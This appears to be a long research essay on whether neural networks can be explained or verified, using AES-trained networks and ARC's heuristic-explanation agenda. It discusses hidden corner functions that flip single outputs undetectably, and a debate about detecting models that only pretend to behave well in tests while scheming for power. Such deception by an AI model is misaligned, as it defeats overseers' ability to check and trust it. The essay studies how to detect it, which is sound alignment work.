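Suppose someone provides a network and a key and claims that the network computes AES with that key on every block. To check this, one can join the network to a reference copy of AES and look for an input that makes their outputs differ. One such input would disprove the claim, and anyone could verify it quickly by running both on it. Proving that no such input exists is much harder. For circuits in general, deciding whether two circuits always agree is coNP-complete, so a fast method that always worked would mean that P equals NP.

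The same holds for ReLU networks with real inputs. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks always differ by less than a chosen amount is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repairs a gap in part of the argument and extends the hardness result to checking whether two networks always choose the same top answer. Programs for these checks exist, but no known method is fast on every pair of networks. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) translates both networks into logical formulas and runs a general-purpose solver, which either proves that the networks match or typically returns an input on which they differ.

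One corner function that reads all 128 input bits, added to a correct AES network, can flip the output for a single block. Testing a million random blocks would find that block with probability 3 × 10^−33. If an attacker could observe the corner unit's output and use real-valued inputs, Shamir's method would find the block with 128 queries. Someone who could read the weights would see it immediately.

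A circuit that flips the output whenever a hash of the block equals a certain 128-bit value could replace the corner function. If the hash behaves like a random function, there is about a 37% chance that no block has that hash value, and the network then equals AES on every block. A person could understand every unit in this network and still have no feasible way to find out whether it matches AES everywhere.

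Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If a network gives the right answer on a million random blocks, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than about three blocks in a million, which still allows roughly 10^33 wrong blocks. Barak and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for their parity networks based on 8,192 random inputs. For 30-bit inputs, such a test can't rule out errors on a few hundred thousand of the billion possibilities.

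An explanation is good enough for estimating averages even without a proof that it is exact. A few wrong blocks among 2^128 have no noticeable effect on how often the network outputs 1, and the matching sampling principle does not require such a proof. The lack of proof matters if a single wrong output could do serious harm.

The AES network that Gerault and colleagues built is easy to prove exactly correct because its structure is known. Each unit receives and outputs exact bits, so one can check the parts separately. The 160 S-boxes have 256 cases each, or 40,960 in total, and each XOR has four. If every part is correct and the connections match the definition of AES, the network is correct on all 2^128 blocks. A similar proof might work for a trained network like that of Huang and colleagues, where each intermediate value has a known place. This method can't be used on a network whose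 parts nobody has identified.

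## Naming the generating function as an explanation of the weights

"It computes AES with a given key" is a short and accurate description of the AES network that cryptographers built by hand. The network with 300,000 weights that memorized a million AES labels is harder to describe. The cipher and the key produce every label it learned, but the network doesn't compute the cipher on other strings. Whether the cipher and the key help explain the network's weights depends on what the explanation is for and who has to find it.

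### Four explanations of one network

One can account for this network's answers by printing its weights, listing the labels, or giving the cipher and the key. A fourth way is to give the training code and the random seed along with the cipher and key, so that anyone could repeat the training.

| Explanation | Length in bits | What it accounts for | Cost of using it | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
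| Weights | 9.6 million | The output on every input | 600,000 operations per input | Anyone with the network |
| List of labels | 1 million | The outputs on the training strings | A few lookups per string | Anyone with the network and the training strings |
| Cipher and key | 32,000 | The outputs on the training strings | One encryption per string | Someone with the key |
| Cipher, key, training code and seed | 65,000 | Every weight, and so the output on every input | About 10^14 operations to rebuild the weights, then 600,000 per input | Someone with the key and the details of the training run |

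(Storing the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 would halve the first length. The last length allows for about a hundred lines of training code but not for the software libraries that the code uses.)

Printing the weights covers everything the network does, because anyone can then run it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a similar account the "straightforward explanation". It is a record of every arithmetic step the network performs on a given input, which formally proves that the network produces its output. Every network has such an explanation, but they consider it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also adds nothing under ARC's matching sampling principle, where the estimator already receives the weights.

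The list and the much shorter cipher give the same million answers, but the cipher also gives an answer for every other string. The network agrees with only about half of those extra answers, so they are worthless as a description of it.

The fourth explanation is the only short one that covers the whole network. It works only if the seed also generates the million training strings. Otherwise the explanation has to include the strings, which take up 128 million bits, over thirteen times as much as the weights. The training must also be repeated with the arithmetic in the same order, because computers round each result, so a different order can change the last digits. Repeating the training is also far too slow for the explanation to count as an efficient compression in ARC's sense.

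Someone without the key can replace the cipher with the list of labels. The list, training code and seed together take a little over a million bits and are also enough to rebuild every weight. No feasible method can do much better without the key. Suppose one program could compress the trained weights to 900,000 bits and another could restore them. Running the restored network on the training strings would give back all the labels, so the two programs would have compressed the labels by 100,000 bits. Coin flips can almost never be compressed that much, so the programs could be used to distinguish AES labels from coin flips. The argument holds even if restoring the weights takes as long as training did.

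### The case for citing the source

Many researchers think of understanding as a kind of compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) illustrates this view with Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. If the shortest account is the best one, the cipher and key are an excellent explanation of the labels. But Kepler's laws also correctly predicted where the planets would be next, while the cipher does not predict what this network will do on its next string.

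Some neuroscientists propose explaining a trained network by describing what produced it: its architecture, training objective, and learning rule. They doubt that the computations inside the network have a simple description. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They conjecture that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may likewise be much easier to understand than the finished brain.

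*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review that discusses this proposal, points out that the dataset is not compact. A large collection of photographs has no short description, so an explanation that includes it can't be short either, unless some set of summary statistics can replace the photographs. A program of a few kilobytes can generate every AES label, so if naming the source of the data is ever enough to explain a network's weights, it should be enough here.

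The training history is also a causal account of the weights. The key determined the labels, the labels determined the gradients, and the gradients moved the weights to their final values. This fully explains why the weights have these values and not others, which no description of the finished network can do, however detailed.

The review also mentions a study in which as many as 95% of a model's weights were redundant, meaning they could be guessed from the other 5%. For the network with 300,000 weights, that would leave 15,000 weights, or 480,000 bits, which is too few to hold a million random labels. A network this close to its capacity can't be that redundant, so redundancy is unlikely to provide a short and fast account of its weights.

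Under ARC's principle, an explanation can be up to a constant multiple of the length of the weights, and a shorter one within that limit has no advantage. ARC sets the limit partly because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, using a similar amount of computation per step. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its length would allow one to write down. A list of a million labels is well within the limit, so there is no need to replace it with the cipher.

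### The case for looking inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, by four requirements for explanations. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger system that uses it. It must also refer only to things that exist, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and be refutable by evidence.

Besides matching outputs, they also require an explanation to be "explanatorily faithful", which means that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. AES-128 has an intermediate state after each of its ten rounds. The unit values in the hand-built network contain all of these states. The network that memorized the labels can't contain them in any form that a feasible analysis could read. If it held even the state after the first round for new strings, anyone who read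 that state could easily work out the key.

The training history traces an unbroken chain of causes up to the finished weights, but it doesn't include the steps by which those weights turn an input into an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction about the heart. "The heart exists to pump blood" correctly gives the heart's purpose but leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that do the pumping.

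Explaining the hand-built network by saying "It computes AES" leaves the same gap. A map showing which layers carry out which round would fill it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, includes a rubric that gives its top rating to end-to-end causal explanations and a middle rating to explanations of one part of a network that can contribute to one. Naming the cipher would earn the top rating only if the map accompanied it.

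Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework is less useful for networks that only memorize, because it aims to explain how networks generalize. They argue that successful networks must contain approximately correct theories of their subject, because otherwise their success on new data would be a miracle. This argument doesn't apply to a network that fails on all new data. They also say that a system has structure if one can describe the process that generated it in fewer bits than the observations. By that definition, the AES labels have a great deal of structure, even though the network has learned only the labels.

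They accept that other kinds of explanation can be useful, and object only to calling them mechanistic. So the disagreement is partly about whether to explain where the weights came from, as a training history does, or how they produce an output, as a mechanistic explanation does. ARC needs whatever helps an estimator predict the network's behavior, which could include both kinds of explanation.

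### What naming the source predicts

The earlier cases provide a way to judge how useful naming the source is in practice. Naming it should help predict what a network does on new inputs, distinguish between mechanisms that give the same outputs, and save computation. An explainer also has to be able to find the source.

Naming the generating function predicts a network's outputs on new inputs only to the extent that the network has learned that function. AES predicts the hand-built AES network's output on every block, but not on inputs between 0 and 1. For transformers trained on linear congruential generators, the recurrence predicts the outputs of the best networks once they have enough context. But we can't tell from the recurrence alone how much context they need, or that only one of five networks trained on the largest modulus would become fully reliable.

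The definition of Speck gives a good estimate of how accurate a well-trained network can be. A calculation that Bao and colleagues based on it reached 62.4% accuracy at seven rounds, slightly above the 61.6% of Gohr's network. The definition is a poorer guide to the kinds of mistakes the network makes. Similarly, rule 54 gives the correct cells but doesn't show which ones the network gets wrong.

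Naming the source of the memorized AES labels doesn't help with individual new strings, but it doesn't make estimates of averages worse. AES outputs 1 on almost exactly half of the strings with any given 64-bit prefix, so the estimate is one half whether it is based on the cipher or on the list of labels, and it misses the same biases either way.

In all these cases, someone has to test or analyze the network before relying on the source to explain it. A network built by hand to compute AES and one that memorized a million AES labels could fit those labels equally well. Their labels have the same source, but only the first network would label a new string correctly.

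### Telling mechanisms apart

Naming the source also doesn't explain how a network reaches a correct answer. The linear congruential generator with modulus 16, multiplier 5 and increment 3 produces 1, 8, 11, 10 and then 5. A network could compute the 5 with the recurrence or with the doubling rule, which uses only the 11 and the 1.

One can distinguish these mechanisms by changing the 10 to a 9. The result is no longer a sequence that the generator could produce. A network that applies the recurrence with those parameters now predicts 0, because 5 × 9 + 3 = 48 is a multiple of 16. A network that uses the doubling rule still predicts 5, because it ignores the last number. Someone who knew only the generator would have no reason to expect either answer. (A real network may do neither, as the experiments by Tao and colleagues suggest.)

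Researchers still lack an agreed definition of when two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study how to decide whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a short algorithm that explains how they make decisions on a task. They note that there is no precise standard for what counts as a valid interpretation.

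The full training history distinguishes any two networks with different weights, because it is enough to rebuild each set of weights exactly. But it does not show whether the networks share a mechanism. Two runs that differ only in the seed have almost identical histories, and their networks might use the same method or different ones. To find out, one would have to rebuild both networks and examine them.

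### Saving computation

Naming the source saves the most work for the hand-built AES network. Running that network once takes millions of operations, while encrypting the block directly takes a few thousand. The saving is even larger for averages. If AES behaves like a random function, one half is the right estimate of the average over all strings with a given 64-bit beginning, with a typical error of about 10^−10. Sampling would need about 2^64 runs to be that accurate.

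For the other networks, the savings are smaller or the answer is worse. Simulating rule 54 takes little computation but doesn't reproduce the network's errors. The calculation for Speck is slightly more accurate than the network, but it needs far more memory and runs more slowly.

The training history of the network with 300,000 weights doesn't save ARC's estimator any computation. Repeating the training takes as much computation as about 170 million runs of the network, and the estimator is allowed that much only if the tolerance ε is below about 0.00008. Even then, retraining would only reproduce the weights, which the estimator is already given.

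ARC's suggestion for AlphaZero, a series of programs that get longer and faster, might improve on this. For the memorized labels, the first and last programs are easy to write down. The first is the training code with its data, and the last is the weights. A program in the middle would have to turn the list of labels into weights much faster than training does.

Such programs exist for weights set by formula. Garcia and colleagues showed how to write facts into a network in one pass through the list. For a network of this size, one pass over a million strings takes roughly 6 × 10^11 operations, less than a hundredth of the number training takes. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for weights that come from gradient descent, and finding one would require understanding what gradient descent does with the labels.

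In its 2026 account of its agenda, ARC describes a possible connection between the two approaches, which it says it doesn't fully understand. Getting a reliable description of a network's structure may require watching the network train, and that description may take the form of programs that would create the same network. If this connection holds, a mechanistic explanation would be built from the training history, and most of the work would be finding the faster programs.

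### Where training begins

In most of the earlier cases, an explainer can easily find the source. There are only 256 elementary cellular automata to try, Speck's definition is public, and testing every setting of a small congruential generator takes far less computation than training the transformer. The hand-built AES network's designers already know what they built. In a reply to a question about *Returning to ARC*, ARC describes a similar case, a hand-written chess program. People would have to write some of the explanation by hand too, which ARC conjectures is not much harder than designing the program.

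The hidden key is the only thing the explainer can't obtain, and whether it is hidden depends on what counts as part of the training process. Suppose a company's training program generates a 128-bit key from its random seed, uses AES with that key to label a million strings, and trains a network on them. ARC's "train and explain" version gives the explainer the seed, and therefore the key.

Now suppose the company buys the same labeled strings from a supplier who keeps the key secret. If all the other random choices are the same, gradient descent takes the same steps and produces the same weights. But the explainer now sees only the strings, the labels and the random choices made after they arrived, so it can't find the key if AES is secure.

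Moving the boundary changes the length of the shortest explanation that the explainer can find. In the first case, the explainer can rebuild the weights from 65,000 bits, and in the second it needs over a million. Moving the boundary doesn't improve the explainer's predictions of the network, because the key affects the weights only through the labels, which the explainer has in both cases. The key only stores the labels in less space, which matters little under a limit of several million bits.

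The boundary also affects what ARC thinks needs an explanation. In the 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano writes that ARC now accepts brute empirical facts only when data comes from an unknown source. By that rule, the same million bits of labels have an explanation if the training program generates them but are a brute fact if the supplier does.

If the system includes the supplier's computer, the key can be found there. If the supplier chose the key by rolling dice, the key is itself a brute fact. Explaining the labels with the key then reduces the unexplained part from a million bits to 128.

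Some questions require the key, such as how often the network agrees with AES under that key on strings with a given prefix. Christiano expects one explanation, about as long as the weights, to be enough for typical questions, but he allows that a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. A question that names the key contains 128 bits that an explainer without the key could not have prepared for.

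ARC's reply about chess gives a similar case. An explanation of a chess network would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person. But someone who already knew the rules could use the explanation to estimate how often the network attempts an illegal move, more efficiently than by sampling, perhaps after some extra work specific to chess. Knowing the source (here, the rules) is useful because the question refers to it, but answering the question still requires an explanation of the network.

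### An unlucky random function

Sometimes an estimator needs a fact that is in the training history but would take a lot of compute to get from the weights. ARC gives the example of a random function that someone selected because its average is unusually far from one half.

Suppose an architecture has 20 bits of weights, and each of the 2^20 settings gives a completely different random function. Each function has 1,000 possible inputs, and its outputs are like fair coin flips. A typical function outputs 1 on 500 inputs, give or take 16. The training algorithm tries all the functions and keeps the one with the most 1s. The highest of about a million such draws is typically 4.9 standard deviations above the average, so the function it keeps outputs 1 on about

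500 + 4.9 × 15.8 ≈ 577

of the 1,000 inputs. Its mean is about 0.577.

An estimator that has only the weights cannot distinguish these 20 bits from any others. If it uses the fact that the architecture produces random functions, its best initial guess is 0.5. It can then run the function on some of the inputs, but a mechanistic estimator has to count each of the rest as 0.5. After 100 runs, its estimate is still off by about 7 percentage points, which is worse than the typical error of about 5 points from sampling 100 inputs.

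If the explanation includes the fact that training kept whichever of 2^20 random functions had the most 1s, the estimator can calculate the figure of 0.577 without running the function. This estimate will typically be within half a percentage point of the true value. The same fact helps with questions about only some of the inputs, because the extra 1s are equally likely to be anywhere. Of any 100 inputs chosen in advance, about 58 should give a 1.

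Any way of checking this statement from the weights takes a lot of computation. Repeating the search takes about a billion runs, one for each function on each input. Counting the 1s takes 1,000 runs, which is ten times as many as the estimator has in this example, and the count would make the advice unnecessary.

The same function could have come from a single random draw, although the chance of a mean that high is less than one in a million. ARC would then not want the explanation to mention the high mean, because the mean would be an accident. Two identical networks can therefore need different explanations if people arrived at them in different ways. This is a stronger reason to cite the history than the fact that it is short. The same reason applies on a smaller scale whenever someone trains several networks and keeps the one with the best score.

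ARC gives two reasons for accepting advice that the estimator can't check. First, in the "train and explain" version, if the explainer succeeds, the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate on average over the random seeds, so the estimator doesn't have to check each explanation. Second, requiring a proof would exclude a true statement that the estimator needs, because even an explainer with access to the search has no short proof of it.

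The original version of the principle has no explainer, and the explanation can come from anywhere. ARC accepts unverifiable advice in this version too. If an explanation may state that a brute-force search selected the weights, ARC sees no reason why it couldn't state that an all-knowing adversary selected them.

The guarantee depends on a trusted explainer and a reliable record of training. Someone who receives a finished network and an explanation from a stranger has neither. If the stranger falsely claimed that the network was the highest of 2^20, the estimator would accept the claim, and its estimate for an ordinary function would rise by almost 8 points.

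If the estimator had to verify its advice, ARC would multiply its time by the length of the weights in bits, to make up for the selection that could have gone into them. In the small example, that factor is 20. Without advice, the estimator and the sampler are about equally accurate at 45 runs, and the sampler is more accurate after that. With 20 times as long, the estimator would have time for at least 900 runs from that point on, enough to check nearly all of the 1,000 inputs, so the bad luck would hardly matter.

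For the network with 300,000 weights, the factor is 9.6 million. With a tolerance of 0.01, an estimate would take almost 10^11 runs of the network instead of 10,000. That is about 6 × 10^16 operations, roughly 600 times as many as training takes, and ARC doesn't expect that much computation to be feasible in practice. Someone who doubted only this network's training history could check it by repeating the training and comparing the weights, which would take about 10^14 operations.

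## Facts about the data and facts about the network

ARC lets an explanation state without proof how a network's weights were chosen. When a network learns from real data, its explanation also has to take some facts about that data as given. But if "the data was like that" is ever a sufficient answer, it could be given for almost anything a trained network does. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, made this one of his main objections to its agenda after he left. ARC recommends his critique to readers who want to understand the obstacles it faces.

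### Where does explaining stop?

Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". One could explain this by the 2008 election and the economic conditions of the time, and in principle trace it back to the Big Bang. None of that history happened inside the network, so Matolcsi calls the pairing an empirical regularity, a fact about the training data that an explanation of the network should take as given.

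The same answer could be given for facts that matter much more. If a model behaves nicely in every test, one could call this a regularity from the training data too, and seek no further explanation. But a model that only pretended to be nice during tests would get the same results, and ARC wants explanations largely to detect that kind of pretense. Matolcsi wrote that ARC would have to draw a line somewhere between the two cases and that he didn't know where.

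According to Matolcsi, ARC's plan at the time was to avoid drawing a line. An algorithm would build up the explanation bit by bit, using a compute budget set as a percentage of the training compute, and a loss function would reward it for explaining the most important things. "Obama follows Barack" would serve as something like an axiom. "The model behaves nicely in tests" would have to break down easily into "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice helps it get power", if the model was in fact reasoning that way. Matolcsi saw no way to construct a language for explanations that allowed both.

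He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. If the model uses both facts in its decisions, an explanation has to include both. By most standards the explanation would be better if it derived both from gravity. But an explainer rewarded for finding that connection might use its compute budget to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Explaining could then take arbitrarily more compute than training, and the budget might run out before the explainer reached anything to do with deception.

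Matolcsi didn't think ARC could avoid this problem by explaining only the model's own thinking. People can't explain many things about their own psychology, and he expected AI psychology to be similar. ARC could limit the explanation to what the model "itself knows", but he doubted that the phrase means anything for a small network trained to find the second-largest number in a list.

Models also depend on things outside themselves. If a model solves problems by running Python code, any explanation of its success has to include why the Python interpreter works. ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much information about the interpreter as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fit with ARC's insistence on explaining the model's actual success, not just the model's beliefs about it.

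One commenter defended ARC by pointing out that training already solves a problem of this kind. A network doesn't have enough weights to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, so gradient descent leads it to memorize some facts and derive others from something more general. A loss function for explanations would only need to take the memorized facts as axioms. Deception would not be one of them, because a deceptive model deceives on purpose, as a result of other things it has learned.

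Matolcsi was not persuaded. He found it unsurprising that a preference for simple models, combined with a lot of data, produces a good model of the world. But that preference does not rule out a scheming model, and explaining the model is harder than training it. The explainer must reliably explain scheming, which may not affect the model's performance, while ignoring everything else that doesn't affect performance.

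### Can the problem wait?

Jacob Hilton replied that the best case for ARC's research didn't depend on the whole plan. He hoped for a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected this framework to be useful for the same reasons that fully reverse-engineering a network would be. But he listed "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that worried him most.

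Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal probably requires a solution, and that a single method for explaining many different networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks perhaps requires one too. He asked Hilton for an example of a useful goal that didn't require one.

After talking to others, Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was basically right about realistic uses in alignment, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data. The only exception they had thought of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. Hilton still thought it would be easier to work out heuristic explanations first and deal with regularities afterward, but he now thought it worth doing some of both in parallel.

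Another commenter asked whether a neural network could generate the inputs from a random seed, which would make the whole question mathematical. Matolcsi's response was that this passes the problem on to the generator, because at some point something has to learn from real data. (With AES labels the regress ends almost immediately, since the generator is a published cipher with a random key.)

In its 2026 account of the agenda, ARC says it has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data. It also says the subject has recently changed from a problem it didn't know how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions.

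### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Matolcsi's critique in 2026, after returning to ARC. He agreed that part of ARC's 2025 position had been worrying. ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. If the value of a queen can be inexplicable, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" can't be as well.

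ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. For example, one should be able to analyze a chess network and predict that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent. This prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing many games. An explanation may take facts for granted only when they describe data from an unknown distribution.

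This makes ARC's claim easier to refute, because if ARC fails to explain a network in a fully specified environment, it can't attribute the failure to an empirical regularity. ARC has not yet passed this test, even on a very small scale. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says explaining the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone.

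He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which phenomena deserve an explanation. The explanation should record all the structure that training puts into the model, whatever questions people later ask about it. As the estimator gets more computing time, it works out more of the endless unstructured details that remain.

The question of what to include arises again when the explainer has to learn about the data. Christiano proposes that it model roughly the same facts as the AI does. Gradient descent teaches a model things by lowering its loss, so an explainer that has learned everything needed to predict the loss should have learned at least everything the model could have. For example, it would learn that typing an expression into a calculator gives the right result, and take that as given.

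ARC argues that data and networks warrant different standards because gradient descent has heavily optimized the weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Leaving aside data poisoning, nobody has optimized nature in this way. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the data from samples, provided that the analysis of the network is mechanistic.

In ARC's simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean. The method uses samples only to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output from that estimate. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network outputs 1 whenever its input is above 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Running 100 samples through the network and averaging the outputs gives a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. Estimating the mean from the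 same 100 samples and calculating the average output from it gives a typical error of about 0.5 percentage points.

Describing real data takes many more facts than a mean, and Christiano wants them to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model's weights, while "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. The second claim would be a fact about the data if the data source drew examples at random and threw out any on which the model misbehaved, but no sensible learner would assume that the source works this way. ARC hopes to derive the model's performance from an enormous collection of simple facts. Sometimes, as with a function sampled at random, there are no facts simpler than the observations.

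This reply is convincing only if complexity is measured in a particular way, which Christiano does not spell out. The statement "the data never includes inputs on which this model misbehaves" takes one line if it can refer to the model, and is long only if it can't. In another comment on *Returning to ARC*, he says he aims to separate learning about the data from analyzing the network, which suggests a rule that descriptions of the data can't refer to the model. The rule would be awkward if a developer had filtered the training data with an earlier version of the same model, because a true description of the data would then have to include a model.

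No one has tested any of this. Christiano says it isn't ARC's main focus, but that ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational environments. He is optimistic about the chances, and expects that if ARC fails at all, it will probably fail in those environments too. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

They still disagree about the agenda as a whole. *Returning to ARC* gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. One of those goals is to separate learning about the environment from testing the model's machinery. Matolcsi had put the chance that the ambitious agenda works at about zero.

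### AES labels on both sides of the line

Neither Matolcsi nor Christiano applies his argument to ciphers, so the conclusions about AES below are inferences from what they wrote and from the assumption that AES is secure.

Christiano's distinction between brute facts and facts that need an explanation is exact for AES labels. The labels are brute facts if an outside supplier keeps the key, but they need an explanation if the training program generates the key and computes them.

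Because the key is hidden, an explanation need not account for the labels, but in both cases it must account for why the network's answers match them, which is a fact about its weights. Without training, the network would agree with AES on about half the strings. It agrees on all of them because training stored the labels in its weights. If someone asks why the network is always right, the answer "the data was like that" explains the labels but not the network. The same reply works for Matolcsi's example. Polite requests may usually get helpful answers in the data, but an explanation of the model still has to account for why it gives such answers.

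When the key is inside the system, "everything has an explanation" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The only known way to explain why a particular string has the label 1 is to run all ten rounds of AES on it and look at the first bit. In Christiano's scheme this is an unstructured detail, which the estimator computes when needed. Nothing further needs explaining, because about half the labels are 1s, as expected. But if 51% of all strings had the label 1, there would have to be a reason, and finding it would be a serious discovery about AES.

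This case also closely resembles Matolcsi's example of the apples and the Moon. The key is a single short fact behind a million observations, and the network never learned it. The case is worse than his in one respect, because a person eventually discovered gravity, whereas finding the key would take a search of ten trillion years. An explainer rewarded for brevity could save 968,000 bits by replacing the list of labels with the cipher and key, but only after completing that search.

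ARC's current scheme removes this temptation for the explanation of the network, since a shorter explanation earns nothing once it is within the limit. But Christiano wants the facts about the *data* to be as simple as possible, and the simplest such fact is the key. Taken literally, his rule would send the explainer on the hopeless search. It has to mean the simplest facts that one can find with about as much computation as training used. He probably intends this, since he expects the explainer to learn about the data in much the same way as the model does, and gradient descent can't find the key either. (Limiting only how long a model of the data may run, as the definition of epiplexity does, would not be enough.)

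### When nobody can find the simplest fact

With a limit on the search, the explainer has to settle for something longer than the key. Three facts would account for the match between the network with 300,000 weights and its training labels:

| Fact about the data | Length in bits | Can an explainer find it without the key? |
|---|---|---|
| The labels come from AES with this key | 32,000 | No |
| The labels are this list | 1,000,000 | Yes |
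| The labels are whatever this network outputs | 9.6 million | Yes |

The last fact is the counterpart of "this model always behaves nicely". It makes the network right by definition, which leaves nothing to explain about its accuracy. Preferring simple facts still rules it out here, because the list is much shorter. The explainer also loses nothing measurable by using the list instead of the key, since no feasible test can distinguish this network from one trained on coin flips.

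The ranking would change if the network matched more than 9.6 million labels, because the list would then be longer than the weights. But since AES is secure, feasible training on labels alone can't make a network of this size fit more AES labels than its weights could store as a list. The bad fact therefore can't become the simplest one available for networks trained this way.

A network that contains the key is different. Suppose someone builds a network by hand to compute AES with the supplier's key. The supplier then provides a billion labeled strings, and the network labels them all correctly. Its weights take up tens of millions of bits, while the list of labels takes up a billion, so "the labels are whatever this network outputs" is now the shortest fact an explainer can find by studying the data and treating the network as a black box.

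If the explainer doesn't use that fact, it does badly in another way. Without the key, its best hypothesis is that new labels are coin flips, so it predicts that the network will get half of them right. But if we ran the network on 20 new labeled strings, it would get all 20 right, which would happen by luck only about once in a million tries. Sampling therefore beats an analysis that learns about the data and the network separately and combines the results only at the end.

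In ARC's example with the normal distribution, 100 samples are enough to estimate the mean. A few hundred labels are consistent with only one AES key, but no feasible method can recover the key from them. Knowing exactly what kind of source produced the data does not help if the unknown part is a key.

The explainer can get around this by looking for the key in the network. After working out that the network computes AES with a particular key, it can test that key on 40 of the supplier's labels. A wrong key would match all 40 with a probability of about one in a trillion. The explainer then has a fact about the data that takes 32,000 bits to state, doesn't mention the network, and correctly predicts that the network will always be right.

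So the preference for simple facts can work even when the data alone doesn't reveal the simplest one, as long as the rule restricts how a fact is written and not where the explainer gets it. This fits with ARC's existing hope of adding each new fact to the estimator's advice when the model learns it. The facts could be scientific, such as a chemical improving refrigerators but destroying the ozone layer, or rules of thumb about positions in Go. ARC expects, on cryptographic grounds, that nobody could recover all of these facts from a finished model, but it thinks one can probably collect them by watching the training.

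For the AES network, this means watching whoever puts in the key. If a stranger instead delivers the finished network, scrambled so that no feasible analysis can find the key, the explainer must either wrongly predict 50% accuracy or assume that the labels are whatever the network outputs, which explains nothing.

Because AES is secure, a key that the explainer can't find in the labels is also one that no network could have learned from them. Natural data, such as text or observations of apples and the Moon, comes with no such guarantee. Gohr's network learned a pattern in shortened Speck that people needed another four years to write down, even though the cipher's definition was public. An explainer with the same budget as training might likewise miss a regularity that the model has found, and then mistake something the model inferred for a brute fact about its data.
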